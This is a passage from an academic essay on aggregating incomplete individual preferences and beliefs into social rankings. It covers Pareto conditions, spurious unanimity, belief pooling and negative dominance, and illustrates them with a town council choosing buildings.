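Society's utilities are 1, −1, 1 and −1. The only changes that both people accept take equal amounts of probability from the last two outcomes and give equal amounts to the first two. Society is indifferent to all of these changes, so it satisfies Pareto preference. But no weighted sum of the two people's utilities equals society's. Adding a constant doesn't help, because every function here sums to zero over the four outcomes. Society's first two utilities sum to zero, and so do the first person's, so the second person's must too if she has any weight. That requires s = −1, which forces t to be 0, and then neither person contributes the 1 that society assigns to the third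 outcome.

We can, however, come as close as we like. With weights of 9 and 10 and a suitable choice of s and t, the sum is 1, −0.95, 1 and −1.05. With weights of 99 and 100, it is 1, −0.995, 1 and −1.005. The two people's weighted utilities nearly cancel, and it takes ever larger weights for the small remainder to produce society's utilities. Representing the same preferences with other utility sets does not help.

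The condition holds in two broad cases. One is when each person's set comes from finitely many functions, as Ben's does. This covers any planner who knows people's preferences only from finitely many answers, since each answer restricts the possible functions by one linear inequality.

The other is when people satisfy a condition of minimal agreement. If their preferences are complete, this means that there are two lotteries such that everyone strictly prefers the first to the second. If their preferences are incomplete, the condition is slightly stronger, and roughly requires that the agreement still hold after small changes in the lotteries. Ann and Ben agree in this way that a library is better than a dump. Having the library instead of the dump is worth 7 to Ann, and 6 to Ben under all his utility functions. If the council values it at 13, then 7 times Ann's weight plus 6 times Ben's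 must equal 13, so neither weight can exceed about 2.2. In the example where closedness fails, there is no such limit, because the first person is indifferent to every change that both accept.

With finitely many outcomes, Pareto indifference needs no closedness condition, because a sum of subspaces is then always closed. The theorem's closedness condition seems mild, since most practical problems involve either finite data or some option that everyone thinks is terrible.

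### Society can be more decided than its members, or less

Pareto preference does not require the council to keep all of Ben's utility functions. The council can rank every lottery by selecting one of them and adding it to Ann's.

| Function used for Ben | Theatre | Pool | Library | Council's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 4 | 0 | 3 | theatre, library, pool |
| even mixture of v and w | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 | library, theatre, pool |
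| w | 1 | 3 | 3 | pool and library tied, then theatre |

All three councils satisfy Pareto preference and give Ann and Ben the same weights, but they disagree about what to build. So society's preference can be complete even if every member's is incomplete, and the axiom doesn't determine how to fill the gaps. This freedom exists for a single profile, but Danan (2022) proves in *Partial Utilitarianism* that no non-trivial rule can always produce a complete expected-utility ranking if it must cover all profiles and compare two options only by people's utilities for those two.

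Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, object that a society may keep any sufficiently small set of functions, and so may discard one that every individual considers plausible. Their remedy, Pareto*, forbids society from judging one option at least as good as another when no individual does. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, add a different condition to the usual Pareto axioms. It implies that if one person cannot compare two options and everyone else is indifferent between them, society cannot compare them either. For instance, Ann is indifferent between getting the theatre for certain and an even chance of the pool or the library. Ben cannot compare these, because v gives the theatre 3 and the gamble 0.5, while w gives the theatre 0 and the gamble 2.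 A council that uses only v for Ben prefers the theatre, by 4 to 1.5, and so violates the condition.

The council that keeps all of Ben's utility functions satisfies this condition. It may still prefer the library to the pool, because Ann is not indifferent between them. The condition therefore separates two ways society can rank options that Ben does not. Society can let Ann's preferences outweigh his indecision, which looks like ordinary utilitarian reasoning, or it can resolve his indecision for him, which is harder to defend if he really has no ranking.

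With this condition, McCarthy and colleagues obtain an additive result that requires neither completeness nor continuity and allows an infinite population. Utilities in their theorem need not be single numbers. In our example, we can assign Ann the pair (u, u) and Ben the pair (v, w), which add up to (u + v, u + w). One lottery is at least as good as another for the council if its expected value is at least as high in both places. The incompleteness comes from how we compare these totals, not from how we add the utilities.

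Society's preferences can also be less complete than those of its members. Suppose instead that Ben's preference is complete and v represents it. Ann prefers the library to the theatre, Ben prefers the theatre to the library, and both can compare every pair of lotteries. If the council has not decided whether Ann's weight should be 1, 3 or something between, it cannot compare the two buildings, because the theatre leads by 1 when her weight is 1 and the library leads by 1 when it is 3. *Coalition preferences with independent prospects* describes a group's incompleteness in this way, as an inability to make certain social comparisons. Pareto preference also permits the extreme case, in which society ranks one option above another only when everybody agrees.

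Baucells and Shapley examine how far settling the trade-offs between pairs of people can reduce such indecision. They assume that each individual has complete preferences and that some pairs have complete joint preferences, which amount to an exchange rate between the two people's units of utility. They also assume that if two groups with no members in common both prefer one option to another, the combined group does too. The exchange rates must then be free of arbitrage, as in a currency market. If one unit of Ann's utility counts for two of Ben's, and one of Ben's for three of Carla's, then one of Ann's must count for six of Carla's.

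### When society respects unanimity only approximately

A council may go against a unanimous preference by accident, or accept an option that is slightly worse for everyone because it is easier to administer. Nascimento proves that, when preferences are complete, no such violation exceeds ε if and only if society's utility function is within ε/2 of a weighted sum of individual utilities with non-negative weights. If we replace Pareto preference with Pareto indifference, the same equivalence holds, but the weights can also be negative.

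When there are finitely many outcomes, the distance to the nearest weighted sum is exactly half the largest violation. We can calculate this distance for the council that attaches no value to libraries by again treating v and w as separate people, so that Nascimento's theorem applies. The council's worst violation involves a lottery with a 6/13 chance of the theatre, a 6/13 chance of the pool and a 1/13 chance of the dump. Ann prefers the library for certain to this lottery and Ben is indifferent, but the council values the lottery at about 2.4 and the library at 0. Some weighted sum must therefore be within about 1.2 of the council's utility for every outcome. One such sum puts a weight of 8/13 on each of v and w and none on Ann. After adding a constant, it gives 1.8 for the theatre, 1.8 for the pool, 1.2 for the library and −6.2 for the dump. The council's own utilities range from −5 to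 3, so an error of 1.2 is about 15 per cent of that range.

For some societies, the theorem gives only a trivial approximation. Nascimento adapts an example of Weymark's with three outcomes and two people. One person wants the first outcome to be as likely as possible, the other wants the opposite, and neither cares how the remaining probability is divided between the second and third. Society cares only about the third. Its utilities for the second and third outcomes differ as much as possible, although both people are indifferent between them, so no weighted sum of individual utilities approximates society's utilities better than a constant does.

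Society's utility function can also be close to a weighted sum while ignoring someone. If society adopts one person's utility function, it never breaks ties in favour of anyone else, so it violates the requirement to prefer an option whenever someone prefers it and nobody has the opposite preference. Nascimento gives an example in which such a society satisfies the approximate version of that requirement for every positive ε. A weighted sum can be made as close as we like to society's function by giving the neglected person a small enough positive weight. The theorem limits how far society's function can differ from some weighted sum, but doesn't establish whether that sum is fair.

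All these results assume that everyone accepts the same probabilities. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) considers people who have only sets of plausible probability distributions. If no distribution is among the most plausible for everybody, exact unanimity requires the planner to exclude some people, and the planner may have to judge everything by one person's preference, even when people's views of the probabilities differ only slightly. Nascimento finds that exact unanimity can also force society to adopt one person's probabilities in a related model, where each person has a complete preference and a single probability distribution, but that approximation helps. If people's tastes lie within ε/2 of one another, society can combine one person's tastes with a weighted average of everyone's probabilities, and its utility function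 will be within ε/2 of a weighted average of theirs.

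## Which agreements should bind society

Ann finds the library better than the theatre, and Ben cannot compare them. Nobody in the town finds the theatre at least as good as the library. Yet Pareto preference does not constrain how the council ranks the two, because it applies only when everyone makes the same positive judgement. A council that adds Ann's utilities to Ben's function v prefers the theatre, by 4 to 3. Kurata and Nakamura think a council should also respect negative agreement, where nobody finds one option at least as good as another.

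### Pareto* and two weaker conditions

Their condition, Pareto*, says that if no individual finds one lottery at least as good as another, neither does society. The council may then prefer the library to the theatre or leave the pair unranked, but it may not judge the theatre at least as good. Ben's indecision does not block a social ranking by itself, as it would under some stronger principles. Pareto* implies two weaker conditions:

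- Non-Reversal: if everyone strictly prefers one lottery to another, society does not find the second at least as good as the first.
- Pareto Incomparability: if nobody can compare two lotteries, neither can society.

Kurata and Nakamura's main theorem takes a single profile in which every individual has a utility set and society has one too. Choose one function from each person's set, in any way at all. Pareto* holds if and only if, for every such choice u₁, …, uₙ, society's set contains a function

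u₀ = α₁u₁ + … + αₙuₙ + β,

where the weights are zero or positive and at least one is positive. Pareto preference has the converse implication, that every function in society's set comes from some choice of individual functions. So Pareto preference limits how large society's set can be, and Pareto* limits how small. A council that gives Ann and Ben a weight of 1 each and keeps all of Ben's functions satisfies both.

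For one half of the proof, suppose nobody finds p at least as good as q. Then each person has some function that gives q a strictly higher value than p. Society has a function that is a weighted sum of these, so it also gives q a strictly higher value, and society does not find p at least as good. For the other half, suppose that for some choice of one function from each person, society's set contains no weighted sum of the chosen functions. A plane then separates those sums from society's functions, and Kurata and Nakamura use it to construct two lotteries that violate Pareto*.

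The theorem also assumes a no-conflict pair, meaning two outcomes where every utility function of every individual ranks the first strictly above the second. The library and the dump are such a pair. Without this assumption, society could consist of two people with complete and exactly opposite preferences. For any two lotteries, at least one person would then find the first at least as good as the second, so Pareto* would never apply, and society could adopt a utility function unrelated to either person's.

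Suppose everyone in town has Ben's utility set. Under Pareto preference alone, the council may discard every function except v and rank the theatre above the pool, although no resident can compare them. Pareto* requires society's set to include every function that belongs to everyone's set, up to a choice of zero and unit. Together, the two conditions require society to adopt exactly the shared set. This seems a natural property to want, since Harsanyi's theorem guarantees the same thing when everyone shares a single utility function.

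Non-Reversal requires much less. It holds if and only if at least one function in society's set is a weighted sum of functions taken one from each person's set. This result assumes that whenever a person strictly prefers one lottery to another, all of that person's functions give the preferred lottery a higher value. Ben's v violates this assumption because it gives the pool the same value as a lottery he likes less. Replacing each of his functions u with the functions u + ε(v + w), for every positive ε, fixes this without changing his preference.

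Pareto Incomparability leads to signed weights, as Pareto indifference did. If we take two functions from each person's set, and all of them are linearly independent of one another and of the constants, society's set must contain a bi-utilitarian sum of them. With n people, this independence requires at least 2n + 1 outcomes. The converse does not hold, because a society could use all of these sums and still rank two lotteries that nobody can compare. Pareto Incomparability never applies to Ann and Ben, because Ann can compare everything.

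### Complete rankings for Ann and Ben

A council may want to rank every lottery, and Pareto* makes this surprisingly hard. The following calculation applies the theorem to the town and does not come from Kurata and Nakamura. If the council's preference is complete, its set contains a single function u₀, apart from changes of zero and unit. This one function has to be a weighted sum whichever function we choose for Ben. Choosing v and then w gives

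u₀ = au + bv + constant = a′u + b′w + constant,

where u is Ann's function and no weight is negative. But u, v, w and the constants are linearly independent over the four outcomes, so the two expressions can be equal only if b and b′ are both zero. The council must therefore rank lotteries exactly as Ann does. Her ranking does satisfy Pareto*, since whenever nobody finds one lottery at least as good as another, Ann doesn't either. It is the only complete ranking that satisfies Pareto*, and it gives Ben no weight.

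Giving Ann a large weight, but not all the weight, does not prevent violations. Compare the theatre with a lottery that gives a 49 per cent chance of the pool and a 51 per cent chance of the library. Ann slightly prefers the lottery, by 1.02 to 1. Ben cannot compare the two, because the lottery is worth 0.51 and the theatre 3 under v, while they are worth 1.98 and 0 under w. A council that uses v for Ben and gives Ann ten times his weight values the theatre at 13 and the lottery at 10.71, so it prefers the theatre although neither resident does. If Ann's weight is more than 124.5 times Ben's, this lottery no longer produces a violation, but one with chances closer to 50 per cent will.

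The result depends on which outcomes are available. Without the theatre, the council can satisfy Pareto* with a complete ranking by adding v to Ann's utilities, which gives 0 for the pool, 3 for the library and −10 for the dump. Over these three outcomes, v lies between Ann's function and w, so a compromise between Ann's function and v is also a compromise between Ann's function and any of Ben's other functions.

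With all four outcomes, the town has to give up Pareto*, a complete social ranking or Ben's influence. If Ben really has no ranking, completeness seems the right thing to give up, and a simpler example supports this. Neither of two guests can compare tea with coffee, even if one of the drinks has sugar, but both prefer either drink with sugar to the same drink without. Their host can serve one of four trays.

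| Tray | First guest | Second guest |
|---|---|---|
| A | sweetened tea | coffee |
| B | tea | sweetened tea |
| C | sweetened coffee | tea |
| D | coffee | sweetened coffee |

For each of the pairs A and B, B and C, C and D, and D and A, one guest prefers the first tray to the second and the other cannot compare them. Under Pareto*, a host with a complete ranking would have to prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, which is impossible. A host who leaves the trays unranked satisfies Pareto*.

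Pareto* seems reasonable when people withhold judgement, but much less so when they have rankings that the planner doesn't know. If Ben has such a ranking, he may find the theatre far better than the lottery over the pool and the library, so it may be false that nobody finds the theatre at least as good as the lottery. Suppose the planner thinks v and w equally likely and measures everyone's utility on a common scale. The theatre then gives Ann 0.02 less utility than the lottery and gives Ben about 0.26 more on average. A complete social ranking that satisfies Pareto* would still have to place the lottery above the theatre, as Ann does.

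### Agreement for opposite reasons

So far, everyone has accepted the same probabilities. When people disagree about probabilities, even ordinary Pareto preference can require society to respect agreements that seem worthless. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to the death. Each assigns utility 1 to winning, 0 to calling off the duel and −5 to losing. Each is 85 per cent sure that he will win, so the duel has an expected utility of 0.85 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 for both, and both prefer to fight.

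The two men's utilities add up to −4 whoever wins. A society that weighs the men equally therefore ranks the duel below no duel, whatever it believes about their skill. Pareto preference, however, requires it to rank the duel at least as high as no duel. Each man wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six, and at most one of them can be right.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. He imagines a poor country with a traditional way of life, where an international organisation offers to pay for a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and techniques to end the traditional way of life. The others want it because they expect a little more convenience and no such upheaval. Mongin argues that this unanimity gives the organisation no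 case for building the bridge. An observer needs reasons for a ranking, and a bare preference is not a reason. If she may take her reasons only from the citizens, she finds that their reasons conflict, so she isn't committed to either supporting or opposing the bridge.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, give a narrower explanation. They accept trade based on different tastes, which cannot be wrong, but think a trade that depends on incompatible beliefs suggests that somebody has made a mistake. The choice between these explanations matters for Harsanyi's theorem because Mongin thinks that spurious unanimity can also occur when everyone knows the probabilities, and even under certainty, which would weaken the Pareto conditions behind the utilitarian sum. On the narrower view, spurious unanimity doesn't weaken those conditions as long as everyone accepts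 the same probabilities. The narrower view seems more plausible. If Ann prefers the library to the dump because she reads, and Ben because he hates the dump's smell, the council has no obvious reason to ignore their agreement.

Spurious unanimity is easy to construct. Suppose Ann prefers outcome X to outcome Y, and Bob prefers Y to X. Ann thinks an event is more likely than not, while Bob thinks it is less likely than not. Both then prefer a policy that gives X if the event happens and Y otherwise to the reverse policy. Mongin shows that, in the standard model of subjective probability, any difference in beliefs produces infinitely many such cases. Spurious agreements also explain the impossibility theorems for people with precise beliefs, because the proofs apply the Pareto principle to at least one genuine agreement and at least one spurious one.

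### Sets of beliefs

Beliefs, like tastes, can be indeterminate. *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) uses a model by the economist Truman Bewley in which each person has a single utility function and a convex set of probability distributions that she finds plausible. She finds one policy at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in her set.

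In their example, the European Commission has to evaluate a climate policy. The French government puts the probability of 4°C of warming under this policy between 10 and 50 per cent, and the British government puts it between 40 and 60 per cent. Danan and colleagues assume that, for each individual, there are two outcomes between which only that individual has a preference. Society then satisfies Pareto preference if and only if two things hold:

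- Its utility function is a weighted sum of individual ones, with weights that are zero or positive and not all zero.
- Every distribution in its belief set is plausible to everyone who has a positive weight.

If the Commission gives weight to both governments, it may use only probabilities between 40 and 50 per cent. When policies have outcomes that matter only to France, Britain is indifferent between them, so the Commission must follow France whenever France has a preference. It can't do this reliably if it uses a probability that France rules out. The same argument applies to Britain. If the French range were 10 to 30 per cent, no probability would be plausible to both governments, and the Commission would have to give one of them no weight.

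Incompleteness makes it easier for society to take everyone into account. When individuals have precise beliefs, any disagreement forces society to ignore someone, but when they have sets of beliefs, the sets only need to overlap. Danan and colleagues contrast this with models in which people are unsure of the probabilities but still rank every option, for example by its worst case. In those models, it can be impossible to satisfy the Pareto principle even if everyone has the same beliefs.

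Pareto* is much more restrictive for beliefs than for tastes. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) describes two politicians who share a belief set in which the probability of state A ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. A reform gives the first politician 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and gives the second the reverse. The status quo gives both of them 0. The first politician expects 10 from the reform if A has probability 0.8, and the second expects 10 if A has probability 0.2. Neither therefore finds the status quo at least as good as the reform, so under Pareto* society cannot either. But the politicians' combined total under the reform is −40 in both states, compared with 0 under the status quo.

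This unanimity is spurious even though the politicians have identical beliefs, because each relies on a different distribution within the set they share. Adding what the first expects at a probability of 0.8 to what the second expects at 0.2 gives the reform a total of 20, but no single probability can produce that total.

With the same assumption about individual outcomes as before, Kurata and Nakamura prove that Pareto* permits only two kinds of society. In one, everyone with a positive weight has the same single probability distribution, which society also finds plausible. In the other, one person has all the weight, and society's belief set includes every distribution in hers. With tastes, a council that was undecided enough could satisfy Pareto* and still give weight to everyone. Making society more undecided about probabilities does not make this possible. This is a strong reason to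 reject Pareto* when beliefs are indeterminate, unless it is restricted to certain agreements.

### Weaker conditions and linear pooling

Danan and colleagues avoid spurious unanimity with what they call the common-taste condition, which applies Pareto preference only to policies whose possible outcomes everyone values in the same way, apart from the zero and unit of each person's utility scale. If there are two outcomes that everyone strictly ranks in the same order, the condition holds exactly when society's utility is a weighted sum, as before, and each of society's beliefs is a weighted average of beliefs that individuals find plausible (linear pooling). The Commission may then use any probabilities between 10 and 60 per cent, even if the French range is only 10 to 30 per cent. The condition gives some guidance in every case, but less than ordinary Pareto preference when the ranges overlap.

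A society that keeps every average of individual beliefs ends up with a very incomplete ranking. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) traces one such criterion to Markus Brunnermeier and colleagues, who worried that psychological biases distort people's beliefs. Their planner prefers a policy only if it is better under every one of these averages. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) also derives a social belief set that contains only averages, so society adds no uncertainty beyond what people already disagree about.

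Kurata and Nakamura restrict Pareto* to common tastes as well. For every choice of one plausible belief per person, society must then find some average of those beliefs plausible. Suppose the reform now gives both politicians 30 in state A and −70 in state B, so it is worth having only if A's probability is at least 0.7. The first politician puts that probability between 0.6 and 0.8 and the second between 0.2 and 0.3, so neither finds the reform at least as good as the status quo. Under the common-taste version of Pareto preference, society could adopt 0.8 as its only belief and approve the reform. The common-taste version of Pareto* prevents this because it requires society to have a belief between 0.3 and 0.6, which is too low to approve the reform.

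A single social belief of 0.5 satisfies the new condition here, since it is an average of any two beliefs that the politicians might contribute, so society can have a complete ranking. If both politicians have the range 0.2 to 0.8, it can't, because two beliefs of 0.2 average to 0.2 and two of 0.8 average to 0.8, and no single belief matches both. Under the two common-taste conditions together, society must then adopt the shared range. For the Commission, the range must include everything from 40 to 50 per cent and nothing outside 10 to 60 per cent. Where no complete ranking qualifies, Kurata and Nakamura suggest that society treat its incomplete ranking as its considered judgement and construct a complete one separately when it has to act. They acknowledge that the completed ranking will not satisfy the common-taste version of Pareto*.

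Requiring identical tastes excludes agreements between people whose tastes differ only slightly, which may seem too narrow. Kurata and Nakamura therefore consider a test in which people also compare policies using one another's beliefs. If the first duellist adopts his opponent's belief, he has a 15 per cent chance of winning and an expected utility of −4.1, so he no longer wants to fight. Respecting only the agreements that pass this test leads to the same averages. The duel also fails Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler's condition, which requires only that some single belief would justify everyone's preference. However, Danan and colleagues point out that if people's belief sets overlap, a version of this condition for sets of beliefs is equivalent to ordinary Pareto preference.

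Gilboa and colleagues had earlier restricted the Pareto principle to policies that depend only on events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. Under this restricted principle, if everyone is indifferent between two such policies, society must be too. These policies are in effect lotteries, so Harsanyi's theorem implies that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. More surprisingly, the principle also determines how society must treat events that people disagree about. If everyone gives some event a probability of one half, everyone is indifferent between a prize if it happens and the same prize if it doesn't, so society must also give it one half. Gilboa and colleagues assume that each person can divide events into ever less likely ones, which lets them extend this result to every event and conclude that society's probabilities are a linear combination of individual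 ones. Ruling out negative coefficients requires further conditions.

Even agreement about probabilities can be misleading. In an example of Mongin's, two people each draw a ball from an urn, with replacement, and see only their own. Say that 10 per cent of the balls are white and the rest are black. An observer asks each person how likely the total number of white balls drawn is to be even. Someone who drew a white ball will answer 10 per cent, since the total is even only if the other person also drew white, and someone who drew a black ball will answer 90 per cent. If both answer 10 per cent, linear pooling gives 10 per cent. But the observer can infer that both drew white balls, so the total is certainly even.

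*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls this problem complementary ignorance. People may agree on a probability only because each has different private information. In the urn example, the problem disappears if the two people hear each other's answers, because each can then work out what the other drew. Averaging is therefore easier to defend for beliefs people hold after talking to each other than for answers a planner collects from them separately.

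## The conflict between Pareto and dominance under risk

The two duellists agreed to fight only because their beliefs conflicted. When people cannot compare some outcomes, unanimity about a lottery can look questionable even if everyone accepts the same probabilities. Suppose every resident has Ben's utility set. They all prefer a coin flip between the theatre and the pool to the library, because on every function the coin flip has an expected utility of 1.5 and the library has a utility of 1. Pareto preference then requires the council to find the coin flip at least as good as the library, and Pareto* forbids the reverse judgement. But no resident finds the theatre or the pool at least as good as the library, so under Pareto* the council can't either. The council must therefore prefer the coin flip to the library without ranking either of the buildings the coin might select above the library.

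Negative dominance forbids this pattern. It says that one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is at least as good as some possible outcome of the second. Lederman (2023) introduced a slightly stronger version in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, which requires some outcome of the first to be strictly better. The principle is hardly controversial if preferences are complete, because when no outcome of the first lottery is at least as good as any outcome of the second, every outcome of the second is better than every outcome of the first, so the second lottery is clearly better. But if preferences are incomplete, the outcomes may be incomparable, and the principle needs a separate defence.

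Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, argue for negative dominance, the principle that one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. Suppose you know the chances, and your preferences match what is better. If you don't prefer any possible outcome of the first lottery to any possible outcome of the second, it is hard to see what could oblige you to choose the first. But if the first were better, you would be obliged to choose it. They then show that negative dominance and a weak Pareto principle together rule out many forms of incompleteness.

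### Two people and one coin

Besides negative dominance, the argument has four premises:

- Personal Good: take two lotteries that give each person the same chance of existing. If, for every possible life, the first gives each person at least as high a chance of a life at least that good, then the first lottery is at least as good. If it also gives someone a strictly higher chance of a life at least as good as some particular life, it is better.
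- Incomparability Transmission: if two outcomes differ only in which of two incomparable lives one person gets, the outcomes are incomparable.
- Small Improvements: if an outcome is incomparable with two others, we can make one person's life in it slightly better or slightly worse and it will still be incomparable with both.
- Richness: the ranking covers the simple lotteries that the argument needs.

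Personal Good is an ex ante Pareto principle: it concerns people's prospects before chance determines the outcome. It applies only when one prospect is at least as good as the other under almost any attitude to risk. It does not settle whether existing is better than not existing.

Suppose that a life as an artist and a life as a banker are incomparable, and remain so if one comes with a little more money. A coin flip decides the careers of two people, Patricia and Peter. A plus sign marks a slightly better version of a life.

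| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed lottery | Patricia artist+, Peter banker | Patricia banker+, Peter artist |
| Matched lottery | both artists | both bankers |

Peter has an even chance of each career in both lotteries. Patricia does too, but whichever career she gets, her life is better under the mixed lottery. The mixed lottery is therefore better by Personal Good.

However, if Patricia is an artist and Peter a banker, the outcome differs from the one with two artists only in Peter's career, apart from Patricia's small improvement. It differs from the one with two bankers only in Patricia's career. By Incomparability Transmission and Small Improvements, it is incomparable with both, and so is the other mixed outcome. No outcome of the mixed lottery is at least as good as any outcome of the matched one, so by negative dominance the mixed lottery is not better.

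We can check this with numbers like Ben's. Suppose an artist's life is worth 3 on v and 0 on w, a banker's life is worth 0 on v and 3 on w, and each improvement adds 0.1 to both.

| | Total on v | Total on w |
|---|---|---|
| Either mixed outcome | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Both artists | 6 | 0 |
| Both bankers | 0 | 6 |

The mixed outcomes are incomparable with the matched ones, but the expected total on both functions is 3.1 for the mixed lottery and 3 for the matched lottery. So a planner who adds up utility functions satisfies Personal Good and violates negative dominance.

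Tarsney and colleagues instead improve the life of one of the two artists in their proof, so that Personal Good favours the matched lottery. Someone who values equality might object that two artists are better than an artist and a banker, in which case negative dominance would not apply. Improving the mixed lottery, as above, avoids this objection because equality counts only against the mixed outcomes.

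A sound Pareto principle has to require that the better outcome be at least as good for everyone. When lives can be incomparable, it is not enough that an outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody. That test produces a cycle when applied to the four trays of tea and coffee in the previous section. So we cannot conclude that the first mixed outcome is better than two artists just because it is better for Patricia and not worse for Peter.

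The argument extends beyond careers. If one of the two "lives" is nonexistence, the argument counts against views on which adding a person to a population can make the result incomparable with the original. It also works with groups in place of Patricia and Peter, so it applies to someone who can compare any two lives but can't compare, say, a gain in total welfare with a loss of equality. This version requires some pair of distributions to remain incomparable whatever happens to everyone else, which most theories with incomparable outcomes seem to allow.

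Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024), in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, work out the consequences for a planner who has a utility set. Their planner may be unsure about the critical level, which is the lifetime welfare above which an extra person makes a population better. Suppose this level could be anything from 0 to 10. In one lottery, there is an even chance that three people exist, with welfare 6, 5 and 5, or that only the first person exists, with welfare 6. In the other, the first person is certain to exist along with either the second or the third, with equal chances, and both people who exist have welfare 5. Each person has the same chance of existing in both lotteries, and the first person is better off in the first lottery, so Personal Good favours it.

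Subtracting c for each person gives totals of 16 − 3c for three people, 6 − c for one and 10 − 2c for two. These are 16, 6 and 10 when c = 0, and −14, −4 and −10 when c = 10. The ranking reverses, so the two-person outcome is incomparable with both others. But the first lottery has an expected total of 11 − 2c, which is higher than the two-person total of 10 − 2c for every c.

Lederman and colleagues assume that society can compare any two outcomes containing the same people. Given a utility set, Personal Good and some basic axioms, every function in the set must then subtract a critical level from each person's welfare, which may be on a transformed scale, and add up the results. The functions can differ only in that level. Adding negative dominance leaves only one critical level, which makes society's ranking complete. The initial assumption is then unnecessary, because the other axioms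 imply it.

### The same conflict within one person

Ben's coin flip violates negative dominance with only one person involved. On each of his functions, either the theatre or the pool scores higher than the library, but which one does depends on the function. The conflict would disappear if Ben were more undecided. For example, if his set also contained a function that gives 0 to the theatre and the pool and 1 to the library, he could not compare the coin flip with the library. Lederman shows that someone whose set contains every increasing function satisfies both negative dominance and independence. But such a person can rank very few lotteries, and cannot even compare one apple for certain with an even chance of ten apples or none.

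His main theorem is about people who can evaluate simple risks. Let (a, o) be a gain of a apples and o oranges, with negative numbers for losses. The consumer wants more of both, but there are some trades of one for the other that she cannot compare with keeping what she has. When a lottery affects only apples or only oranges, she finds it exactly as good as getting its average outcome for certain. The proof has four steps.

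1. She is indifferent between nothing and an even chance of gaining or losing 4 apples, and likewise with oranges. By independence, she is also indifferent between nothing and equal chances of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).
2. Replace (−4, 0) with (−4, 4), and (0, −4) with (4, −4). Each change is an improvement, so by independence she prefers the new lottery to nothing.
3. Two of the new outcomes, (0, 4) and (−4, 4), differ only in apples, so an even chance of them is as good as (−2, 4). The other two, (4, 0) and (4, −4), differ only in oranges, so an even chance of them is as good as (4, −2).
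4. By independence again, she prefers an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2) to nothing.

If she can't compare either of these two trades with not trading, she violates negative dominance. Lederman then weakens the assumptions. The consumer can be averse to risk, or value extra apples less the more she has. She can also accept some trades between apples and oranges, as long as at least one suitable pair of trades remains incomparable with not trading.

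One option is to give up independence, and Lederman constructs a theory that does. Call a lottery "good" if its possible outcomes are all comparable with one another. The consumer values a good lottery at its average. An even chance of (4, 4) or (−2, −2) is good, because gains in apples come with gains in oranges, so she values it at (1, 1). The even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2) also averages (1, 1), but its outcomes are not comparable, so she is free to treat it differently. Independence still holds among lotteries whose outcomes are all comparable.

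The theory also includes stochastic dominance, the principle that we should prefer a lottery that gives better chances of good outcomes. Incomplete preferences make this harder to define. Compare equal chances of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2) with a lottery that gives a 70 per cent chance of (2, 2) and otherwise nothing. For every possible outcome, the second lottery gives at least as high a chance of something at least that good. The usual definition therefore ranks it as better, even though only the second lottery could leave the consumer with nothing. Lederman's definition instead requires that the lotteries can be divided into pairs of equally probable slices, with each slice of the better lottery at least as good as its partner. He proves that this principle, the rule for good lotteries and negative dominance are consistent with one another.

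The failures of independence are odd, though. The consumer is indifferent between nothing and a fair gamble on apples, and between nothing and a fair gamble on oranges, but not between nothing and an even chance of each gamble. People who reject independence usually do so because they care about a lottery's worst outcomes. That doesn't seem to explain this case, and Lederman says a new justification is needed. He also found no simple utility formula for the theory.

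*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) draws the opposite conclusion from a similar example. A new employee can take a salary of $160,000 with 35 days of holiday, or an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is worse than the certain package in both respects. If she values money and holiday linearly, she would presumably prefer the certain package, even if she can't compare it with either of the gamble's outcomes. Negative dominance forbids that preference. Francis and Gustafsson call this an "overall-ranking fetish", because the principle makes her care whether one package is better overall, and not only about the money and holiday that would make it better. This objection seems right to me for Ben too. He has a reason to take the coin flip, because each of his functions gives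 it a higher value, and I don't think his missing preference between the buildings cancels that reason.

### Opaque sweetening

The philosopher Caspar Hare described an earlier puzzle about incomparable outcomes in 2010. Suppose a coin flip will decide what the town builds, and Ben can choose between two plans.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain plan | theatre | pool |
| Sweetened plan | pool+ | theatre+ |

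Each improvement adds 0.1 on all his functions. The sweetened plan gives him the same chances of better buildings, so by stochastic dominance he should prefer it, and all his functions rank it higher, by 1.6 to 1.5. But he won't prefer the improved pool to the theatre if the coin lands heads, or the improved theatre to the pool if it lands tails. He knows this in advance, so by the statewise principle he need not prefer the sweetened plan now.

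Hare cautiously favoured prospectism, the view that we should choose the option with the best probability distribution over outcomes. The usual objection is that prospectism can require an option that is certain not to turn out better. Doody (2019), in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, thinks this objection is too quick but argues that prospectism faces worse problems. Schoenfield takes the statewise side, holding that expected value matters only as a guide to actual value, so we cannot be obliged to choose an option that we know will not have more actual value.

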